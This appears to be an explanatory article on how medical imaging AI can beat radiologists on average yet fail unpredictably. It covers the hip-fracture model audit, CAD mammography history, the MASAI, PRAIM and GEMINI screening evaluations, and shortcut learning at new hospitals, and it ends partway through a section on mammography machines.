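# What medical imaging AI teaches about overseeing systems that are superhuman but brittle

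## What does it mean for an imaging AI to be superhuman but brittle?

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an X-ray, a mammogram or another scan and returns a score for how likely a disease is, a mark around a suspicious spot, or a verdict that the scan is normal. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled scans instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. According to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, and about three-quarters of them were for radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets scans.

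Some medical imaging AI systems match or beat specialists on average at particular tasks. They also fail on scans that a specialist would find easy, and nobody can reliably predict which scans. Doctors, hospitals and regulators have spent years learning to supervise such systems. People who supervise general AI models, such as chatbots and software agents, increasingly face a similar problem.

### Where AI enters a radiologist's work

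A radiologist usually reads images for another doctor, who is treating the patient. For example, an emergency doctor may want to know whether a hip is broken. A technician takes the image, and the radiologist examines it, compares it with older scans and the information in the referral, and writes a report that the emergency doctor acts on. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes uses for AI at almost every step, from choosing the scan to drafting the report. AI has four uses at the reading step, and they differ in how much a human still looks at.

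In the mildest use, software checks incoming scans and moves the ones that look urgent up the radiologist's list. The 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* gives bleeding in the brain and clots in the lung as typical targets. A radiologist still reads every scan, so if the software misses an urgent one, the direct effect is a delay.

Software can also mark findings on the image with outlines or a score while the radiologist reads, and the radiologist decides. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) calls this "concurrent overlay" and notes that the AI has no vote.

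An AI's judgment counts toward the decision when it acts as one of two readers. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists judge each mammogram, and a rule settles their disagreements. AI can replace one of the two, and the choice of rule then matters a good deal. In the workflows that *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) tested, a second radiologist reads every case on which the AI and the first radiologist disagree. A simpler rule is to call the woman back if either of them flags the mammogram. In one German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the simpler rule raised the share of women called back from 13.4% to 25.5%. The 25.5% is an upper bound, because the simulation left out the meeting at which radiologists would have dismissed some of the alarms.

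Finally, AI can read alone. Software that detects diabetic eye disease has done so for years, but breast screening had no such product until September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara announced a European safety certification for one. The AI reports the exams it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist seeing them, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This is attractive because about 97% of screening mammograms turn out to be normal, by the company's figure in The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The same reasoning applies to chest X-rays, of which only 1% to 20% show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026).

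### How to score a reader

The same measures apply to a human reader and to a machine. Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 60 of them have cancer. (Sossavi and colleagues put the typical European figure at about 50.) Suppose also that the reader catches 90% of the cancers and clears 95% of the healthy women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back for more tests | 54 | 497 | 551 |
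| Cleared | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags: 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears: 9,443 of 9,940, or 95%. The recall rate is the share of all women called back, here 551 of 10,000, or 5.5%. (In machine learning "recall" is another word for sensitivity. In screening it never is.)

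Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. In this example, only 54 of the 551 alarms are cancers, or 9.8%. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 166 to one, so even a 5% error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than true ones. On a test set of 200 diseased and 200 healthy cases, the same reader would produce 180 true alarms and 10 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 95%. Researchers often build their test sets this way because a realistic one would require experts to read thousands of normal scans to find a handful of diseased ones. Accuracy is even less useful, because a reader who cleared every woman without looking would be right 99.4% of the time.

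All of this assumes that researchers know which 60 women have cancer. They score readers against a reference standard, which is the best available judgment of whether each woman has cancer. For a woman who was called back, it may be a biopsy. Women with a clear result don't get biopsies, so researchers have to wait to see whether a cancer appears before the next screening. Such a cancer is called an interval cancer. Until these cancers appear, researchers can't distinguish the reader's six misses from correct clear results.

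Most imaging AI produces a score, say between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. Scores above a threshold (or operating point) count as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, so a sensitivity and specificity describe a system at only one threshold.

To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This area equals the chance that the system scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. In the example there are 60 × 9,940 = 596,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.98 means that the system puts 98% of them in the right order. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if a fault divided every score by 100. But no score would then reach a threshold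 fixed beforehand at 0.62, so the system would flag nobody.

### The hip-fracture model

Something close to that last possibility happened in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), a study of a model for finding broken hips. The model dates from 2017, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. The study is still worth describing in full because few others documented a system's superiority and its failures with equal care.

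Hip fractures are common in old age, and some are hard to see. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected fracture get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and have further scans, and only about a third of those patients turn out to have a fracture. The researchers trained a neural network on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 11% of which showed a fracture. They then selected 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without from emergency patients whose images were not used in training. The reference standard combined X-ray reports, later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up.

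Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same 400 X-rays on diagnostic-quality monitors. The model's AUC was 0.994 and theirs, taken together, was 0.969. At its chosen threshold of 0.62, the model had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, while the best figures among the radiologists were 94.5% and 97.5%. Eight other doctors, reading on ordinary hospital ward screens, did worse than the five radiologists. Half of the 400 X-rays showed fractured hips, but this did little to inflate the model's AUC, which was also 0.994 on all 4,577 held-out hips, 14% of which had a fracture.

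The scoring somewhat favoured the model. Radiologists could call a fracture definite, likely or unlikely, or rule it out, and either of the two middle answers meant that the patient needed another scan. The main analysis counted only a definite fracture as a positive, which made sense because the researchers wanted to know how much extra imaging the model could save. But a radiologist who wrote "likely fracture" and asked for a CT scan had not missed the fracture. When the researchers counted such answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a 95% confidence interval (0.958 to 1.000) that includes the model's score. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history, which they would normally have. Oakden-Rayner writes in her doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2022), that the experiment tested visual skill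 and not the whole of diagnosis. The model's lead was real on the researchers' chosen measure, but it was probably smaller in any sense that a patient would care about.

A radiologist then audited all the model's errors, looking for a pattern. The model had made only ten, an error rate of 2.5%, by missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. Several of the errors were on hips with abnormal bone, so the radiologist checked all 400 X-rays for such hips and found six. Some had Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone, and others had a badly deformed femoral head (the ball of the joint). The model had got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50%.

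Three errors in six hips give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88% for the true error rate, and even that range understates the uncertainty, because the auditor defined the group after seeing where the errors lay. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an audit is meant to discover possible dangers, which a larger sample can then confirm or dismiss. That seems right. The six hips support a warning about abnormal bone, but not an estimated error rate of 50%.

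In a stranger case among the ten errors, the model missed a fracture in which the broken pieces had plainly moved apart, the sort of case the researchers describe as simple for a human. This miss could not have been predicted from the scores for each type of fracture. On moderately and severely displaced fractures, the model's AUC was 1.000, against 0.990 and 0.946 for the radiologists. A fracture can rank above almost every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold for a positive result. Heat maps of the image regions that most affected the output suggested one explanation. The model relied heavily on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, which forms part of a smooth arc in an intact hip, and often responded little to the outer edge, even where the break was obvious. In the missed case, the displaced pieces happened to line up into something like an intact arc. The researchers offer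 this as a guess, since it rests on a single error and heat maps of this kind are unreliable.

The last test ran the unchanged model on X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, of 40 hips with a fracture and 41 without. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result, but at the threshold of 0.62 sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the model missed ten of the 40 fractures. Specificity was 100%. The model still ranked broken hips above healthy ones, but many of the broken ones scored far lower than they would have in Adelaide.

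The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to restore the model's sensitivity. Sensitivity was then 97.4% and specificity 87.8%, or five false alarms among the 41 healthy hips. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the new threshold using the same 81 images they tested it on. With so small a sample, the true sensitivity at the old threshold could be anywhere between roughly 59% and 87%, but that whole range is below the 91.8% to 97.9% measured in Adelaide, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. Oakden-Rayner admits in the thesis to having no reasonable explanation for the shift, and concludes that the model appears more "brittle" than a human.

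### Three claims inside one word

A superhuman but brittle system outperforms experts on average over a defined set of cases, but fails badly and unexpectedly on some of those cases or on cases outside the set. The word "superhuman" can refer to three different claims, and the hip study supports only one of them.

It supports the claim that the model was better on average, with the reservation about scoring, but only on the cases the researchers had defined. They had excluded every hip with metal implants, for instance, which removed more than a quarter of the hips in the Adelaide data. This exclusion did little harm because everyone knew about it and the software could recognise the metal and set those images aside, but nobody had known to do the same for Paget's disease.

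A higher average score does not show that a model is better on every kind of case. On the nine subtlest fractures, the radiologists scored higher than the model, 0.982 against 0.964, though nine is again a tiny number. Such reversals are to be expected because humans and software tend to make different errors. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) reports that 60% to 70% of human errors in imaging are failures of perception, as when a reader finds one abnormality and stops looking for a second. Software does not stop looking, but it can rely on features that predicted the disease in its training data and mean nothing elsewhere. A human and a machine with identical scores will therefore tend to miss different patients. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives Knowable Magazine the example of an imaginary tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists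 find 90%. The radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the tool missed.

The study did not test whether the model was better than radiologists in every setting. Stanford's radiologists had labelled the X-rays, but the researchers did not score any radiologist on them as they had in Adelaide, so there is no human score to compare with the model's AUC of 0.980. AUC was also the wrong measure to use, because it measures how well the model ranks X-rays, while a hospital has to act on a verdict for each one. If Stanford had installed the model with its Adelaide threshold, these figures suggest it would have missed one hip fracture in four.

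## How well does imaging AI perform in real use?

The researchers tested the hip-fracture model on stored X-rays, and no doctor used it to treat a patient. Most studies of imaging AI work this way. In a clinic, radiologists see the software's output and may follow it, ignore it or read the image differently because of it, so a test on stored images can't show whether patients benefit. American breast screening is an expensive example.

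### The first generation of mammogram software

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms. CAD marked spots that looked like tumours or like the tiny calcium deposits that can accompany them. The radiologist read the image unaided and then checked the marks. In early studies on stored images, the software marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for CAD in the early 2000s, and by the end of the decade radiologists used it on most American screening mammograms.

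*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 US centres, seven of which installed computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 women barely changed. Most of those mammograms were on film, which left open whether CAD would do better on digital images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so other differences between centres may have hidden a small benefit, though a large one would have been hard to miss in samples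 of this size.

The early evidence showed that CAD could mark a missed cancer, but not that a radiologist would pick out that mark among all the false ones. Insurers paid for CAD and hospitals bought it before anyone had measured this, and the large study of digital mammograms came 17 years after approval. Today's neural networks are far more accurate, so CAD's failure doesn't mean they will fail too. But software can be widely adopted and do well on stored images without providing any benefit, which is why the trials of the newer systems matter so much.

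### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial. When its final results appeared in January 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. After 19 exclusions, 52,872 women had standard double reading by two radiologists and 53,043 had AI-supported reading.

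In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the radiologists saw the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots, but only after they had looked for themselves. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists slower to raise an alarm over a low-risk exam and more alert with a high-risk one.

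Only 7.2% of the exams scored 10, so most women had one reader instead of two. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group (61,248 against 109,692), though this doesn't measure the hours they spent. They still found more cancers with AI, 338 against 262, or 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. The number of false alarms was almost the same, 772 with AI and 765 without.

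Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. The researchers therefore chose as their main outcome the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that surface in the two years after a clear result. That number should be lower if AI helps to catch dangerous cancers early.

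*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the rates is 0.88, which most news coverage reported as a 12% reduction. The press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, and ScreenPoint Medical, the software's manufacturer, credits it with contributing to a reduction of that size in its announcement, *MASAI RCT*.

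The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The p-value was 0.41, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten.

The trial established non-inferiority. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so it passed narrowly. A screening programme short of radiologists can conclude that it could cut readings by 44% without missing many more cancers. That is valuable, but a weaker claim than "12% fewer cancers". Gommers and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted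 by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also calls the reduction nonsignificant but still backs AI-supported reading.

The same caution applies to the report of 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes. That figure compares 43 cases with 59, and a rough confidence interval from those counts runs from about 51% fewer to 8% more.

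Sensitivity did differ significantly, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, so AI found them earlier. Others may be overdiagnosis, which raises sensitivity without helping anyone. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from extra detection at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers.

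The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread beyond where they formed. The most common in situ type showed no increase in its low-grade form, which is the most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of MASAI's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also involved only 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

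### Observed and simulated gains in Germany and Scotland

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI and covered 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study's 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used software from Vara, where Stefan Bunk is chief technology officer. The software tagged more than half of the exams as normal. If a radiologist cleared an exam that the AI rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where to look again.

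The radiologists saw this alert on 2,233 exams and changed their minds on 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because each exam had a second reader who might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in exams that the AI had tagged as normal.

PRAIM's main result is that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while calling back slightly fewer women. These are estimates from a statistical model. In the raw data, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the group without AI, and they called back more women in the AI group, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

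The researchers adjusted the counts because radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the AI software. Some used it for exams already tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. The researchers learned of this while collecting data and had to replace their planned analysis with one that weighted exams by the AI's tag and by which radiologists had read them. Several checks supported the new analysis, but a radiologist's choice may still have depended on something that nobody recorded. Random assignment would have removed that concern.

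The types of extra cancer detected are also less reassuring than in Sweden. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was in situ. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Data on interval cancers, which might show how much of the increase was overdiagnosis, were not yet available when the study was published.

PRAIM's reported 56.7% reduction in reading work comes from a simulation, although the company's own account, Vara's *PRAIM*, calls it "not a theoretical efficiency gain". Radiologists in the study read every exam. The researchers then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal, and found that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading and recalls 15% lower. They directly observed that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged as normal and 67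 seconds on any other.

The GEMINI evaluation in Aberdeen also combined observation with simulation. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women who attended routine screening in 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's result. Senior readers then reviewed the 1,345 cases that the first two readers had cleared but the AI had flagged for recall. They called back 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased the number detected by 10.4%.

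Those 11 cancers were actually observed, but the number is small. The senior readers had instructions to call women back even for subtle changes, so part of the gain may come from their lower threshold for recall rather than from the AI. But one in five of the women called back had cancer, about the same as in the clinic's routine work, so the extra recalls were no more likely than usual to be false alarms.

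The extra look increased the number of readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. GEMINI's other headline figures, up to 31% less reading work and no rise in recalls, come from adding a simulated change in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was clear. The 31% assumes one person does each extra review, and it falls to 19% if three do. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot capture how people would change their behaviour. A first reader who knows no colleague will check a clear result might read more carefully, or start to rely on the AI. At least one live study supports the general idea of replacing a reader with AI. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

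GEMINI's percentages also leave out many women. An IT fault kept 4,992 exams from reaching the AI, and another 1,260 fell outside its permitted use, for example because they did not consist of the four standard views. The IT fault probably only shrank the sample, since detection and recall rates were similar in the affected women. But the limits on permitted use would still exclude some exams in practice, so the average benefit across all women who attend screening would be smaller than 10.4%.

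Screening programmes disagree about how much evidence they need before adopting AI. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and Vara says that 40% of Germany's screening centres use its software. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI in the public breast screening programme, and the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes a larger British trial, EDITH, as the next step. The Swedish regions at least have evidence from a randomised trial, which American buyers of CAD lacked.

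### Worse results from similar software

Other evaluations were much less favorable. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, that ran Transpara 1.7.1 on 26,693 past screening mammograms. MASAI had used version 1.7.0. Radiologists had called back 7.2% of the women, while the AI put 14% in its highest risk category. Calling back everyone in its top two categories would have caught 94% of the cancers, but it would have meant calling back 41.8% of the women.

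The researchers also stressed that a low-risk result from the AI was almost always right, with a negative predictive value (the share of cleared women who are healthy) of 99.8% or 99.9%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a reader who cleared everybody in the previous section's example of 10,000 women would score 99.4%.

AuntMinnieEurope describes an evaluation by a British hospital trust, whose breast screening unit in Derby ran an AI product silently on 9,547 cases between December 2023 and March 2024. The AI would have called back 13.6% of the women, while the radiologists called back 3.2% after discussion. It missed eight of the 91 cancers that the radiologists found, including seven that both human readers had flagged. The Derby radiologists found no pattern in the type of cancer or breast tissue, and concluded that the product was "unreliable and not safe to be used in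 clinical practice".

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI. It used only the 91 cancers detected during the evaluation, so the radiologists were very unlikely to do worse than the AI, which could get credit for a cancer they had overlooked only if they agreed with it on a second look. Still, the AI did miss cancers that, like the displaced hip fracture, were obvious to two humans, and nothing warned anyone that the software would fail.

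Strangely, the successful evaluations contain similar numbers.

| Evaluation | Exams the AI flagged | Women the radiologists called back |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (score of 10) | 7.2% | 2.1%, with AI support |
| GEMINI, Aberdeen | 14.6% | 4.5%, before the extra look |
| Derby | 13.6% | 3.2% |
| Los Angeles, highest category | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Los Angeles, top two categories | 41.8% | 7.2% |

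In every row, the AI flagged far more women than the radiologists called back. This is a serious fault if flagged women are automatically recalled, but a much smaller one if somebody looks again first. In Aberdeen, nearly two-thirds of the extra looks took 30 seconds or less.

The results then depend on how people respond to the flags. Exams that the AI flagged but the radiologists had cleared made up 12.4% of all exams in Aberdeen and 11.9% in Derby. Reviewers in Aberdeen called back 55 of those women and found 11 cancers. Reviewers in Derby looked at 1,135 such cases, called back one woman, and found no cancer. The groups were similar in size, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in cancers found. The Derby software may have marked the wrong places, or the Derby reviewers may have dismissed marks that the Aberdeen reviewers would have followed up. Counting the interval cancers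 among the women whose flags the Derby reviewers dismissed would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Drafted reports and general-purpose models

Each of these systems looks for one disease on one kind of image. Newer models draft the whole report, and interest in them comes partly from a shortage of radiologists. According to figures from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, cited in the company Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 while the workforce grew by 4.7%.

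The evidence from real use is thin and mostly concerns speed. Huang et al. (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a model that Northwestern Medicine, an American hospital system, built for its own use. Radiologists who started from the model's drafts finished their reports about 15% faster, and colleagues who reviewed a sample of the reports found no difference in quality. The time saved is useful, but the study was done by the model's own developers and does not show that the drafts made radiologists more accurate.

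General-purpose models such as ChatGPT can also interpret scans. Companies' claims about these models' medical skill are hard to check, so independent tests are more useful. One of the hardest is Radiology's Last Exam, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The lab keeps the cases private, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. In September 2025 radiologists diagnosed 83% of the 50 cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model about 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

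A second version in 2026 has 200 cases and changes the scoring. Models must state their confidence and may answer "I don't know". Confident correct answers earn the most points, confident wrong answers lose as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, so much of the remaining gap in scores comes from models answering when they should have declined. Several models would have scored higher if they had declined more often. Models trained for medicine were among the worst at declining, answering nearly every case and often getting it wrong.

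In this recent, independent test, general models did not beat radiologists on difficult scans, but they came close on accuracy. The scores probably understate what is now possible, because newer models have appeared since and accuracy was rising fast in late 2025. The lab picked cases that radiologists themselves struggle with, so the test is of little use for judging everyday work.

### Which tasks AI does better than experts

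Whether mammography AI beats radiologists when it reads alone depends on how researchers measure the radiologists' performance. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises a review of 16 studies. In experiments where radiologists read a prepared set of mammograms, the AI had an AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. When researchers instead used radiologists' original decisions in consecutive screening exams, the two performed about equally. Radiologists in an experiment may lack earlier scans, see unusually many cancers and know that no patient depends on the answer, so it makes sense that they would do worse there. The hip-fracture study had part of the same weakness. For screening, it is therefore safer to say that the AI is about as good as radiologists than that it is better.

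Newer software may not change this much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share stayed at about 45%, so the update helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Still, 45% is impressive because radiologists had cleared these women. Many healthy women also get the top score, so someone still has to work out which of the high-scoring women have cancer.

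Most of the measured gains come from doctors working with AI. In MASAI, radiologists were told to call back any woman in the AI's extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of the 655 women in that group. We can't tell from the trial how much of the 29% rise in detection came from the scores, the marks or the radiologists' closer attention to risky exams. Outside radiology, Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients that also tested doctors working with software. Doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted the growths on the screen and in 40.4% without it.

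Diabetic eye disease is an exception, because researchers tested the software as the only reader. Sánchez reviews a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Those figures met targets that the researchers had set in advance with the FDA. Meeting them makes the software good enough to use alone, but not necessarily better than an eye specialist. For mammograms, a hospital that uses MASAI's software with a different threshold or different reading rules can't assume it will get the same results as MASAI.

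## Why does a system that beats experts fail at another hospital?

Imaging software is usually first tested on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data. A good result shows that the software works on similar scans, but another hospital has different machines, patients and routines. Researchers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. To measure its effect, they test the system on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data, which is called external validation.

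Systems fail at new hospitals for several reasons, and the right fix depends on the reason. Adjusting a threshold mostly fixes some faults. Others require a new model, and a few have little to do with the model.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, for which they trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% at a network of hospitals in Indiana.

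The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It was also much lower on each training hospital alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Part of the higher combined score must therefore come from differences between the two hospitals.

In the mixed test set, most X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most of those without it came from the NIH. The AUC is based on pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. Going by the published rates, in about 73% of these pairs the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score would get all of those pairs right. It would tie on the 25% of pairs in which both X-rays came from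 the same hospital, which count as half right, and get the last 2% wrong. Its AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on their data and got 0.861.

A network can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. When the researchers trained one to do so, it was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. But the network didn't need the marker, because most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

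To check whether networks use this ability when predicting pneumonia, the researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

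The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. The evidence for that is convincing, but the decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals in the last column overlap.

A model trained only on one hospital's scans can have the same problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the storage system kept one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand afterwards.

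*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech et al., 2019) measured how much of a model's skill can come from such clues. From a hip X-ray alone, the networks could identify the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and predict whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The researchers then retested the fracture model with healthy hips chosen to resemble the broken ones in more and more respects.

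| What the healthy and broken hips had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Those, plus weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of those, plus hospital factors such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. Someone who has just fallen probably goes to the emergency department, gets an urgent order and ends up on a particular scanner. These facts are real evidence of a fracture, but the doctor already has them, so a doctor who also factors in the model's score counts the same evidence twice. In a simulation, the double counting reduced accuracy only a little. The worse problem is that the model added no information about the bone.

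Both studies are now old, and their networks worked from heavily shrunken images. Shortcuts weren't inevitable even then, since the Adelaide hip-fracture model kept its AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of matching, though the researchers had fewer factors to match on. Shortcuts also remain a problem. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes later work showing that networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that models which relied on such cues did worse in new settings.

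External validation doesn't catch every shortcut either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model might learn to detect the tube. It could look accurate at every hospital that tested it but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

### A new machine changes the scores

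Software can also fail at a new hospital without having learned anything false. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested Mia, a commercial product, on the stored mammograms of 55,916 women. The women had attended routine screening in the Aberdeen region between April 2016 and March 2019, several years before the GEMINI evaluation there.

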